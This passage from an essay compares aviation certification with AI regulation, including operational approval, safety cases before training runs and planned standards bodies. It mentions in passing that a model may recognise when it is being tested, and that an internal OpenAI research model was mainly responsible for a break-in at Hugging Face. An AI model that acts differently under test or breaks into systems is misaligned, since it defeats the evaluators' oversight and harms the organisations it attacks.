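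Aviation's methods also assume that engineers can list a system's functions and test them under representative conditions. Engineers can't list the functions of a model that people use for almost anything, and they can't test it under representative conditions when it may recognise a test. A certificate issued anyway could give a hospital false confidence. Certification also comes too late to prevent some accidents. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule only for products on sale would not have covered it.

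People who favour the aviation model see the same difficulties as reasons for caution. The FAA would not approve an autopilot for passenger flights if its manufacturer said it was too complex to assess. British regulators set a target for automatic landing before anyone had agreed how to show that a system met it, and the airlines had to wait. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, argues that AI companies should work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with redundant systems that stop one human error from causing a disaster. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he also thinks new laws will not be enough without a new science of controlling autonomous AI.

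The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of certification. The objections are convincing against a single certificate that declares a general-purpose model safe, but much weaker against certifying a particular use, such as the prescription checker. There, a hospital can state the function, fix the model version and limit the harm with a simpler safeguard. If the developer withdraws that version after a year, the hospital has to repeat the tests or stop using the checker. This is expensive, but airlines accept similar costs.

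The operational approval of airlines is a better comparison for AI training and internal use. That approval depends on how the airline operates, and the FAA can narrow it at any time. An AI regulator with similar powers could require a safety case before a training run and restrict a company's work after an incident, without having to certify each model.

Such a regulator would need standards to apply. OpenAI has called for international standards that include shared definitions of high-quality safety evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, which they hope to form by early 2027. Aviation companies also help write their own technical standards, but a public authority decides whether meeting them is enough.
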